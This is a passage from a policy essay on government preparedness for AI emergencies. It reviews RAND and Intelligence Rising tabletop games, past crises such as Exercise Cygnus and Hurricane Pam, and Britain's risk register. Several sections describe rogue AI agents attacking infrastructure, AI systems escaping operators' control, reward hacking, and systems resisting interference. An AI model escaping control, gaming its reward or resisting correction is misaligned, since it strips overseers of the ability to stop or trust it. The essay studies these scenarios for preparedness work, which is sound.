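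The COVID-19 pandemic supports the case for setting limits on emergency powers before they are needed. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, and Cato thinks that timing made the reforms needlessly partisan. Time limits can also allow a fast response. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to parliament unless both houses approve them.

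An objective trigger is more difficult because, in the worked case, the developer's warning is the only evidence at 2 a.m., and few governments have an independent body that could check it by morning. Cato replies that its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours, but it does not specify which powers the governor could use then. Without the power to suspend an account, the governor might be able to do little more than make phone calls.

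The evidence required could instead depend on the power being used. Suppose suspending a few accounts for three days costs £2 million, and waiting three days for an independent finding would add £100 million to the damage if the warning is true. Acting immediately is then worthwhile if the warning has more than a 2 per cent chance of being true. A national shutdown that cost £3 billion and prevented £5 billion of damage if the warning were true would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 60 per cent. A legislature could let officials order the suspension on the basis of a developer's report alone, but require an independent finding for the shutdown.

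Requiring new evidence for every renewal could also end an emergency too soon. After two weeks, officials might have found no new sign of the model, either because they had removed every copy or because a remaining copy was inactive. That uncertainty would not justify an indefinite power to shut down data centres. The legislature could let the shutdown powers expire on schedule and put the duty to keep searching into ordinary law, since searching restricts hardly anyone.

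## What exercises and past emergencies show

Nobody has tried a plan like the one for a model running on rented computers in a comparable emergency. The evidence that such planning works comes from games, past disasters and a few experiments, much of it unrelated to AI.

People who judge a past emergency often confuse three questions: whether anyone foresaw it, whether anyone planned for it, and whether the plan helped. Anyone who looks only at who survived can draw the wrong lesson. A family may foresee a kitchen fire and agree to leave by the back door, then find it locked and the key missing. Another family with no plan may get out because a neighbour saw the smoke.

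### RAND's games about AI crises

A *tabletop exercise* is a discussion game in which officials or experts work through an invented emergency. RAND has run a long series of them about crises caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparing beforehand, and usually play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss options that their fictional staff have drawn up and recommend what the president should do. Then the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected turn, and they discuss it and make recommendations again.

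Note-takers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare several runs of a scenario to find which questions the decisions depended on, and which capabilities and *playbooks* (ready-made response plans) the players wished they had.

| Scenarios | Games | Dates | What the players face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls |
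| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then attacks AI infrastructure |
| Business and Civil Society; Cyber Surprise; European Energy; Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula; Remote Control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | AGI advances faster than governments can manage it |

In all four Robot Insurgency games, players argued about who had launched the attack, because the best responses were incompatible. They thought the United States should prepare for a move against Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's urgent help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. They found some measures that made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of essential services.

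Players also wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance, backup systems for food, finance and health care, and a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. They disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous robots themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck machines needed for the recovery.

The seven games on unrest described in RAND's 2026 report *Infinite Potential* led to similar complaints. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence, hacking and physical attack in time to respond. They thought hostile messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. Players also found that America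 and its allies lacked a way to identify an attacker and respond together.

RAND used the 26 other games to collect players' views on what a country would need if public trust, the economy and control of the technology might all be collapsing. The topics ranged from business to energy in Europe and Korea, so players could identify needs that would not come up in a purely military scenario.

### What players' opinions can establish

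A game can show that experienced people don't know something they would need to know. If a former deputy secretary can't say who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, either nobody has it or the right people don't know who does. The ministry can quickly check which is true. Finding such gaps is the most useful result of these games, and it is useful even if the scenario is unlikely.

Players' opinions are much weaker evidence that a capability would work. In Robot Insurgency, players asked for ways to counterattack a rogue AI, up to and including electromagnetic pulse weapons. A two-hour discussion could not show whether any of these would have stopped the AI. Players also had no budget, so they could ask for another capability without giving up anything else.

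Some of the findings follow from how the exercises were designed. Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity in the first half, so players were bound to want better ways of identifying attackers. Running 40 games instead of four would have produced the same finding. Girven, one of the RAND researchers, wrote of 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND now counts its games in the hundreds. Running more games makes it more likely that someone will raise a good idea, but it cannot correct a mistake in the scenario that every group received.

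The players were also unrepresentative of the people who would be in charge. Across the four Robot Insurgency games, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials and the other 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. One game had a single official among its 12 players. The Societal Warfare games included law students. RAND sought varied backgrounds, which is sensible for collecting ideas but makes the games a poor guide to how a real cabinet would behave.

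Smith and colleagues planned a better test, in which some later groups would have the missing capabilities or a draft playbook. If RAND assigned groups to these conditions at random and had outside judges score the decisions without knowing which group had made them, the comparison would show whether a playbook improved decisions in the game, but not whether those decisions would work outside it.

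Brian Donohue, a security researcher, made a related complaint about company exercises. He told Hurley, a reporter for IT Brew, that most people hold them because they heard it was a good idea, and end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with nothing to measure afterwards. Other practitioners recommend choosing the measures beforehand, such as response time and whether staff alerted the right people. In the case of the model on rented computers, a ministry could call the cloud company at two in the morning and time how long it took to reach someone able to suspend an account. That would be better evidence of whether the company would cooperate than an hour of discussion.

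### Intelligence Rising

RAND's players all advise the same president, while teams in a game called Intelligence Rising compete to build transformative AI. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all.

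Each turn, the teams choose up to two policy actions and decide what AI research to fund, without knowing what the others will do. They can keep their choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling a die. Because players can attempt almost anything, the game can produce conflicts its designers did not write into it.

Teams often stole AI models or research secrets, and the victims tended to discover late in the game that they had lost their lead. Companies assured governments that they cared about safety and then often neglected it. Governments reacted slowly. The teams usually split into an American bloc and a Chinese one, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Good endings nearly always required rivals to cooperate. A pause before AGI often prevented a catastrophe, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede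 that such caution may be less realistic.

The finding about theft is probably the most useful, since companies can protect their model files without knowing whether a race will happen. The findings about war are weaker. The rules put the teams in a race from the start, so the game cannot show how likely a race is. Facilitators also decide whether an attack or a treaty succeeds, and their own views of international politics must affect those decisions.

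The same three people helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results. They disclose this and took some precautions. A fourth author who had not facilitated any games led the analysis, and each facilitator wrote down lessons separately before the group discussed them. But the facilitators had been exchanging impressions for years, and had filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. They may remember the most dramatic of the other 26 best.

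*Intelligence Rising*, a description of the game by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where it began, lists making this kind of AI and its risks "feel more plausible" among its aims. That is reasonable for teaching but awkward for research. Players tended to start out worried about privacy and disinformation and end up worried about catastrophe. They may have learned something, or they may only have been responding to a game that gave them more powerful AI every turn. Tetlock's scenario exercises inflated experts' estimates in a similar way.

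The players were also an unusual group. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to do so, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. Most players came from Europe or the United States and felt more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

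The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly to surprise the players, and actual progress turned out closer to the game's pace than to their expectations. But they built the game around large companies and gave start-ups no role in the main story. By 2024 they acknowledged that small firms were producing the best AI systems. A government that used the game to decide which companies to contact would have chosen the wrong ones.

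### Britain's influenza plan

Real emergencies can test a plan in ways that a game can't. Britain had planned for a pandemic before COVID-19, and people at home and abroad regarded it as one of the best-prepared countries in the world. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The government had a single pandemic strategy, written in 2011 and based on influenza. Hallett found that officials virtually abandoned it when the new virus arrived. The strategy gave too little weight to preventing the disease from spreading, and to the economic and social damage the response might do. Above all, Britain had no system it could quickly expand for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected.

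Exercises had exposed some of these weaknesses. In 2016, more than three years before COVID-19, the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. In *Lloyd*, an article for the local government magazine The MJ, Peters quotes the exercise's final report, which correctly concluded that Britain's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic.

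Officials then failed to act on many of the exercise's recommendations. According to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, they had meant to update their plans by 2018, but had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations by June 2020. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that in Scotland, eight of the 22 were still incomplete when COVID-19 struck, including expanding social care and checking that protective masks fitted staff.

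The inquiry also heard that central government had kept the lessons secret from local government, although councils are responsible for much of social care. By 2019 the follow-up was two years behind schedule. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* describes how preparations for a no-deal Brexit delayed it further.

Finishing the work would not have turned an influenza plan into a coronavirus plan, but it would have helped in some ways, since masks that fit and spare places in care homes are useful against both diseases. The exercises of the 2010s also covered coronavirus outbreaks, so officials had a chance to notice the difference. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, told the inquiry that Britain might have avoided even its first lockdown if it had learned from other countries. That claim can't be tested directly, and Hallett is more cautious, writing that better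 preparation might have avoided some of the losses.

To stop lessons from being lost, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Governments would have to publish the findings within three months and a plan of action within six, as reported in Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. These deadlines would make it much harder to shelve the findings of another exercise like Cygnus. But a government could meet every deadline while rehearsing the wrong disease, so it would also need to vary the emergency. AI exercises would have the same flaw if they always began with a foreign spy stealing a model.

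### Hurricane Pam

American officials had rehearsed a very similar disaster before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's investigation of Katrina, describes a July 2004 exercise in which more than 300 people worked through a fictional storm of that name. The planners predicted a flooded city, hundreds of thousands of people needing evacuation after the storm, and hospitals whose generators would fail before patients could leave. They were right about the kinds of failure but greatly overestimated the death toll, predicting 67,000 deaths when Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people.

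The exercise came very late. Planners began work in 1999, after a hurricane narrowly missed the city, and asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000. Most of the money arrived in 2004, with a deadline for spending it. This left so little time that the planners reversed the usual order, holding the exercise first and writing the plan from it. FEMA considered their proposal too expensive, so the planners cut six of its 14 subjects, including evacuation before the storm. FEMA witnesses told the Senate that other plans already covered evacuation and that the money was better spent on the aftermath.

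Senator Susan Collins gave a harsher account, reported in Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). She said that states had planned to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the city's levees, but after funding cuts they simulated a weaker storm without an evacuation. FEMA postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel. Collins said that nobody produced further planning documents until it was too late.

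Transport was the most damaging gap. At a workshop in July 2005, planners estimated that they had done less than 10 per cent of the work on moving people. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall. City officials warned that they had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the buses. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before Katrina arrived, when it was nearly too late to assemble the buses.

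The unfinished plan still helped. Rescue crews followed its "lily-pad" method, taking thousands of people by boat or helicopter to the nearest dry ground, from which others were to move them to medical centres. Responders also set up two of the three planned centres. The Senate's investigators judged the method only half successful, but concluded that the exercise had improved the response and that an earlier one would have improved it much more.

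Foresight was good but the plan was incomplete, and the parts that planners had worked out in detail worked best. *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate's full report, found that Pam and other exercises had put officials at every level on notice. Those warnings alone did not secure the 1,200 drivers needed. Comparing the finished and unfinished parts of the plan gives better evidence than most case studies, because both faced the same storm under the same officials. The comparison is imperfect, since finding that many drivers may be harder than agreeing on where to land a boat.

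### Shell before the oil shock

Shell is the most famous success in scenario planning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat the usual story that scenarios helped Shell do much better than its rivals in the 1973 oil crisis. That story comes largely from Pierre Wack, who led the work and described it in a 1985 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead".

Oil companies mostly planned by assuming that demand would keep growing as it had before. Wack's team at Shell asked what the exporting countries would want. Some were earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground and let the price rise. By 1972 the team was warning Shell's managers of a sharp break in the market and showing them that the calm future most of them expected would require several "miracles" at once. In October 1973 Arab exporters cut production during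 a war with Israel, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled.

The team had not predicted the war, but it had understood the pressure pushing oil prices up. It is harder to establish whether this helped Shell. Wack admitted that the early scenarios interested managers but changed little of what they did, so he redesigned them to challenge the managers' assumptions directly. He believed that Shell then understood the crisis and slowed its investment in refineries sooner than its competitors did.

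Wack was judging his own work 12 years later. Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, disputed parts of the familiar account in a 2012 article. Shell's results also depended on where it owned oil, what its rivals did and how much freedom its national companies had. No one can work out how it would have done without scenarios. In 1973 Shell agreed to buy half of the oil company Gulf's nuclear-reactor business, which lost a great deal of money. If the scenarios contributed to Shell's good decisions about refineries, they may also have encouraged this purchase.

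The case is therefore good evidence that scenarios can help people understand a change before it happens, but weak evidence that they raise profits. Wack's team also faced a narrower problem than transformative AI poses, since it could look up how much oil each country produced and how much money each country needed.

### The 2009 bank stress tests

American bank regulators acted with much less foresight. They began their *stress tests* in February 2009, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed and when investors did not know which large banks would survive. The Federal Reserve and other agencies calculated how much each of the 19 largest bank companies would lose over two years if the recession became worse than expected. In the adverse scenario, unemployment averaged 8.9 per cent in 2009 and 10.3 per cent in 2010, and house prices fell by 22 per cent in the first year.

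In May the Federal Reserve published the results for each bank. The 19 banks could lose about $600 billion, and ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital to absorb losses. Each had six months to raise its share, and the Treasury promised to provide money if private investors would not. Nine met their targets by the November deadline, and the tenth, the car-finance company GMAC, took more money from the Treasury.

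The regulators needed a scenario harsh enough to show which banks were weak, and a way to make those banks stronger. The scenario did not have to be an accurate forecast, and it was not an especially good one. Unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, higher than in the severe case, while house prices fell much less than that case assumed.

Confidence in the banks did recover, but not only because of the tests. The Federal Reserve was also lending and buying assets on a huge scale, and the government was guaranteeing bank debt. The economists Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino examined how share prices moved when the results came out. They found that investors had already largely worked out which banks would fall short, but learned something from the size of the shortfalls. This suggests the tests provided new information, though less than their reputation implies.

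In 2010, European regulators stress-tested 91 banks and found that only seven needed more capital, €3.5 billion in total. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks. A stress test is evidently of little use if the scenario is too mild or regulators are reluctant to publish bad news.

The American tests gave each weak bank an amount to raise, a deadline and a place to get the money, while many of Cygnus's recommendations had to wait until officials had time for them. But the tests did nothing directly for smaller banks, almost 300 of which failed in 2009 and 2010. They also came after the crisis had begun, so they are better evidence for the value of a well-designed response than for the value of preparing early.

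### Experiments on planning methods

Case studies cannot show what would have happened without a plan, but an experiment can compare people who use a method with people who do not. Few good experiments on scenario planning exist, and most measure what people think or choose in a classroom.

In a 2013 study of management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning improved decisions, as they measured them, and reduced the effect of a problem's wording on the students' choices. Tetlock's exercises, by contrast, made experts less accurate. These findings are compatible, because a person may consider more options after reading scenarios and still misjudge how likely each one is.

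Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the pre-mortem, which asks people to imagine that a plan has failed. They gave 178 participants a plan for handling an influenza epidemic and found that the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan more than other methods of criticism. That is useful if planners are usually overconfident, but lowering confidence in a good plan would not improve it. The experiment did not show that the participants produced a better plan.

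The strongest quantitative evidence is on games in which people play opposing sides, and it comes from Kesten Green's 2002 paper *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*. Green described six real conflicts to people without saying how each had ended, and asked them to predict what the parties had decided.

| Method | Participants | Forecasts | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |
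| Game theorists' analysis | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play between the parties | 933 | 158 | 64% |

Role-play forecasts were 36 percentage points more accurate than those of people thinking about the conflict by themselves. This gives some support to games like Intelligence Rising, where teams respond to each other's moves, and less to RAND's format, where everybody is on the same side. But the 158 forecasts covered only six conflicts, so they were not independent tests, and a different six might have given a smaller difference. The participants also chose between a few possible outcomes of disputes among people, whereas in a game about AI, people have to invent both the outcomes and the machine's behaviour.

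None of these experiments followed real organisations through a real emergency. A health ministry could get closer at modest cost by choosing 20 of 40 hospitals at random to practise working on paper, then switching off a minor computer service in all 40 without warning. If practice raised the share of hospitals that coped from 50 to 80 per cent, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about half the time at best. The ministry would need more hospitals or several rounds, but it would learn more about its own plan from even a few rounds than from another case study of the oil industry.

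### Missing failures and invisible successes

When preparation prevents a disaster, there is little evidence that it did. Suppose a plan, if it works, halves the yearly chance of a hospital computer failure from 10 to 5 per cent. The chance of a year without a failure is then 95 per cent if the plan works and 90 per cent if it does nothing, so one such year is weak evidence that it works. An official who began 50 per cent confident in the plan would be only about 63 per cent confident after ten years without a failure. By then the official will probably have another job, and a successor may propose cutting the plan because no failure has occurred.

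The year-2000 computer problem shows that it can be hard to tell afterwards whether preparations were needed. Many programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been a fantasy. Countries such as Italy, which had started late and spent less, also had few serious failures, which supports the second view. But those countries often depended less on old computers and used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired.

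Remembered successes have the opposite bias. Suppose 200 companies try scenario planning, the method is useless, and each has a 5 per cent chance of describing a major event shortly before it happens. About ten will look prophetic by luck. Business schools will teach the most impressive of the ten, and the other 190 will have no reason to publish their scenarios. Shell's understanding of the oil market was probably not luck, because Wack could explain the reasoning behind it. But one famous success does not show how often other companies' scenarios succeed.

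Public inquiries distort the record too, because governments usually hold them after disasters and rarely examine at such length an emergency that went well. Britain's influenza strategy and the plan for New Orleans are well documented largely because so many people died. Someone who read only inquiries would conclude that plans almost always fail, the opposite of the impression left by management books.

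Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing cases before they know the results, or by counting all of them. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared government spending on disasters with later damage across American counties. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 of future damage. This is better evidence than a famous case because it includes places where nothing memorable happened. But the study was not an experiment, and counties that obtain preparedness money may be better run in other ways. It also concerns storms and floods, which happen often enough to count.

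No comparable record exists for AI emergencies, but governments could start one. Before each exercise, a ministry could write down what it expects to find and how it will measure success, then publish the result even if the exercise reveals nothing new. It could also record near misses, including cases where a plan existed and staff ignored it. RAND could publish a list of every run from its hundreds of games, so that readers could see whether the 37 in these three reports were typical.

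## Why plausible but unwelcome scenarios are neglected

Britain planned badly for a pandemic and New Orleans planned late for a flood, but officials in both places had agreed that the danger deserved a plan. With some AI scenarios, officials never reach that agreement. A ministry may leave a scenario out because somebody examined it and found a good reason to spend the money elsewhere, or because nobody examined it. Only in the second case is the scenario neglected, but an outsider who sees no plan can't tell which case it is.

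Plausible but unwelcome scenarios go unexamined for at least four reasons. Official rules exclude them, voters do not reward examining them, people who raise them risk looking foolish, and they are unpleasant to think about. The evidence about rules and voters is fairly good, but the evidence about careers and psychology is thinner and comes mostly from fields other than AI.

### What Britain's risk register leaves out

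Britain is a useful case because its government publishes many of its rules. Officials keep a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a version of it, the National Risk Register, for businesses, charities and emergency planners.

*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee report from December 2021, describes the older rules, under which officials included a risk according to its likelihood over the next two years. Mengesha and colleagues report a further limit that excludes emerging risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, but their sources date from 2018 and 2021. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) give more recent rules.

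| Rule | Earlier | Now | Effect on a scenario in which an AI system escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead officials look | Two years | Five years for accidents and natural hazards, two for deliberate attacks | Depends on whether officials call the escape an accident or an attack |
| Smallest likelihood | 1 in 100,000 a year, according to Mengesha and colleagues | The lowest published band is "below 0.2 per cent", with no stated minimum | Little, because published estimates are far higher |
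| Kind of risk | Sudden and long-term risks in one assessment | Long-term risks in a separate document | Keeps it out of the register |

The time limit matters most for a danger that is growing. Suppose the chance of an AI escape is 0.5 per cent this year and doubles every year. The chance over two years is about 1.5 per cent, which scores 3 on the government's five-point scale, but over five years it is nearly 15 per cent, which scores 4. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records the astronomer Lord Rees telling the Lords that two years was too short for threats that rise year on year, such as engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks. He wanted planners to look perhaps 20 years ahead.

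The government says it uses the shorter period for attacks because malicious threats change quickly. An AI agent that breaks into a company without any human wanting it to doesn't fit either category well. As in an accident, nobody intends the harm, but the agent looks for weaknesses as an attacker would.

The likelihood limit would exclude very little even if it still applied. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, puts the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10 to 20 per cent. Spread evenly over the five years, even the lower figure is about 2,000 times the reported limit. The estimate would also put loss of control in the same likelihood band as a pandemic, which the British government rates at 5 to 25 per cent. But the estimate is hard to interpret because "loss of control" can mean anything from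 one unauthorised action to a system that nobody can ever stop.

Whether the UK government prepares a worst-case scenario for a risk depends mostly on whether it classes the risk as acute or chronic. A risk is *acute* if it is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood, and *chronic* if it gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. An acute risk gets an entry in the government's risk register, with a "reasonable worst-case scenario" (the worst plausible version, after officials discount the highly unlikely ones) and the capabilities needed to respond. The government classes AI as chronic, so AI instead has a chapter in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which officials intended for longer-term planning.

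In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister, Jarvis (2026), made no such promise in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, but said that the science and technology department had its own AI risk register, which did include them. Two other ministers gave answers with the same title. Lloyd of Effra (2025) had said the previous November that the possibility of superintelligence should be taken seriously, and Narayan (2026) said in March that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress. The government therefore knew about the scenario but had not put it in the document that hospitals and companies plan from.

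The UK Government published the new edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. Defence Online (2026) counted seven additions, including cyberattacks on water and police systems, interference in elections, and a category called "digital resilience failure". The government's guide mentions AI as a tool that makes cyberattacks faster and easier, but none of the additions it describes is an AI system acting without its operators' permission.

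The government can defend this in two ways. It withholds some sensitive risks from the public, so the classified assessment may include an escape. It also prepares for consequences that many risks share. For example, a hospital whose computers stop working needs paper forms whatever the cause. Such preparation works well for the victims of an AI incident, but it helps much less with finding the AI system and shutting it down, which requires planners to know the cause.

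Classifying AI as a chronic risk is also hard to reconcile with how the government handles other long-term dangers. It treats climate change as chronic but still lists heatwaves and floods in the register. Officials could likewise keep AI on the chronic list and add an AI escape to the register as an acute event.

The people who compile a risk register may add a scenario once something like it has happened. They added digital resilience failure after a faulty CrowdStrike software update disabled computers around the world in July 2024, and an entry on water after reported attacks on water companies. Learning from events is sensible, but a register that grows mainly this way will be late to include new risks.

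### Voters reward relief more than preparation

Even a risk on the register may get little money. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined whether voters reward preparedness. It compared the vote for the president's party in more than 3,000 American counties, in elections from 1988 to 2004, with federal spending there on disaster relief and preparation. The party did better in counties that received more relief spending, but spending on preparation had no detectable effect on its vote.

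Voters rewarded disaster relief but not preparation, and the government's spending followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparation. If each dollar of preparation saves an estimated $15, a president who spent $10 million on it could prevent $150 million of damage but would gain no votes, while spending the same amount on relief after a flood would gain some.

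Counties that receive relief differ from those that do not, including in how badly the disaster hit them, and statistical adjustments may not remove every difference. Voters may also be uninformed more than ungrateful, since it is easier to tell who sent a relief cheque than who had a culvert strengthened.

No comparable study exists for AI, but preparation for AI is at least as hard to see. If a government keeps engineers on call at night, the public sees no benefit until something goes wrong. Public alarm may change the government's incentives, but probably in favour of visible measures such as hearings and bans rather than a working list of emergency phone numbers.

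Disasters can make preparation popular for a while. Defence Online reports that since COVID-19, Britain has committed about £1 billion to health protection alongside a new pandemic strategy, and £1.83 billion to a network of biosecurity centres. An AI disaster could also prompt spending on preparation, but it would come too late to help with that disaster.

### The cost of sounding like fiction

Astronomers who warned about asteroids in the 1980s and early 1990s called the reaction they got the "giggle factor". In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and by 1998 NASA had adopted a goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. The chance of an impact on Earth had not changed, but it had become easier for serious people to ask for money to study it.

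Climate scientists may face a similar pressure. In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared past climate assessments with what had happened since and found that scientists had tended to underestimate several important changes. They suggested that researchers lean towards "less drama" because restraint looks professional. The pattern does not prove that anyone softened a warning, because the models may have left out some physical processes.

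There is less evidence about AI. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The New York Times reported that this put about $1.7 million of his shares at risk, though OpenAI later said it would not take them away. The episode shows that speaking out can be expensive, but the risk came from being free to criticise an employer and would have been the same if his criticisms had sounded ordinary.

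*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held with a research centre in March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five futures, chosen partly because their dangers were "largely neglected". Outsiders could not learn who had said what, and the organisers asked readers to approach extreme scenarios with an open mind. These precautions are weak evidence that some people found the subject awkward, because policy meetings on dull subjects often use the same anonymity rule.

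Embarrassment now explains less of this neglect than it did. The Strategist notes that building artificial general intelligence seemed like science fiction only a few years ago and now attracts hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year. British ministers have discussed superintelligence in answers to Parliament. Other scenarios probably remain very hard for officials to raise. For example, an official who suggests planning for a prime minister who uses AI to stay in office after losing an election is raising doubts about their own boss.

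### Discomfort and the habit of continuity

People avoid information that may upset them even when it would be useful. In *The Ostrich Effect* (2009), Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi found that investors checked the value of their portfolios more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling, although a loss would seem at least as important to know about.

People also tend to expect the recent past to continue. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) followed flood insurance policies that American households bought between 2001 and 2009. The typical household kept its policy for only two to four years, less time than people usually stay in a home. Some may have dropped it to save money, but many probably took a few years without a claim as a sign that they didn't need insurance, even though a few dry years do not make a river less likely to flood.

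Governments can also neglect a danger that nobody considers strange. Britain's "War Books", the classified plans for responding to a direct threat to the country, date from 2004, according to Defence Online. Officials were still revising them in 2026. Peaceful years at home may have made war seem remote, although tight budgets and other emergencies would explain the delay equally well.

A vivid story can also make a danger seem more likely than it is, so a government may ignore an AI scenario for years and then overreact to it within weeks.

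### When dismissal is justified

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think most alarming AI scenarios deserve to be ignored. The register already contains 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, so officials can give each only limited attention. Planning for a hypothetical coup would leave them less time for people who already show signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts while using chatbots.

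Experts' alarm is also a poor guide to which scenarios to drop from the list. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts estimated that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2031 would be at least 85 per cent.

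That figure looks too high, possibly for several reasons. The areas overlap, so one event could count in several. A catastrophe is defined as either a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, and a financial loss of that size is much easier to imagine than a million deaths. The experts may also have overestimated each danger because they considered it separately, as Tetlock's experts did with Canada. In any case, a government could not treat 18 of 24 areas as its top priority.

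Most frightening predictions do not come true. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar surveyed security experts, who on average gave a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and no attack occurred. That does not make the forecast wrong, but a government that had prepared for every danger rated that likely would have prepared mostly for events that never happened.

Planners have to dismiss many scenarios, but they can check whether they have done so fairly by replacing an unfamiliar cause with a familiar one while keeping the likelihood, harm and cost of preparation the same. For example, a ministry might decline to prepare for an escaped AI system that has a 5 per cent chance of causing £1 billion of damage. If it would prepare for a criminal gang that posed the same danger and cost as much to prepare for, then it did not reject the AI scenario because of its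 likelihood, harm or cost of preparation.

The ministry should also be able to explain briefly in writing why it has set a scenario aside. It should identify the step that could not happen, or show that even the cheapest useful preparation would cost more than it is worth, and then state what evidence would reopen the question. It is not enough to say that the scenario sounds like a film or belongs to another department.

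The British government took disruption of Russian gas supplies off the register in July 2026, explaining that Britain no longer depended much on Russian gas. This is a good reason because anyone can check it, and officials would know to reconsider if imports resumed. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a good reason for their view that preparation for nanotechnology can mostly wait, since they explain why later work would be nearly as good.

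The published evidence does not justify leaving AI escapes out of the risk register. The register includes a pandemic with a similar estimated likelihood, and it includes heatwaves even though climate change, a chronic problem, makes them worse. Officials may have a better reason that is classified. They could also reasonably distrust the 10 to 20 per cent estimate for AI escapes, but then they should record their own.

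### The Hugging Face attack as a test of foresight

The July 2026 attack makes it possible to compare what people had written about AI agents exceeding their limits with what anyone had done about it. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Britain published its new register the next day.

The general idea was old. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems pursuing almost any goal would tend to gather resources and resist interference unless their designers prevented it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, discussed "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing the intended task.

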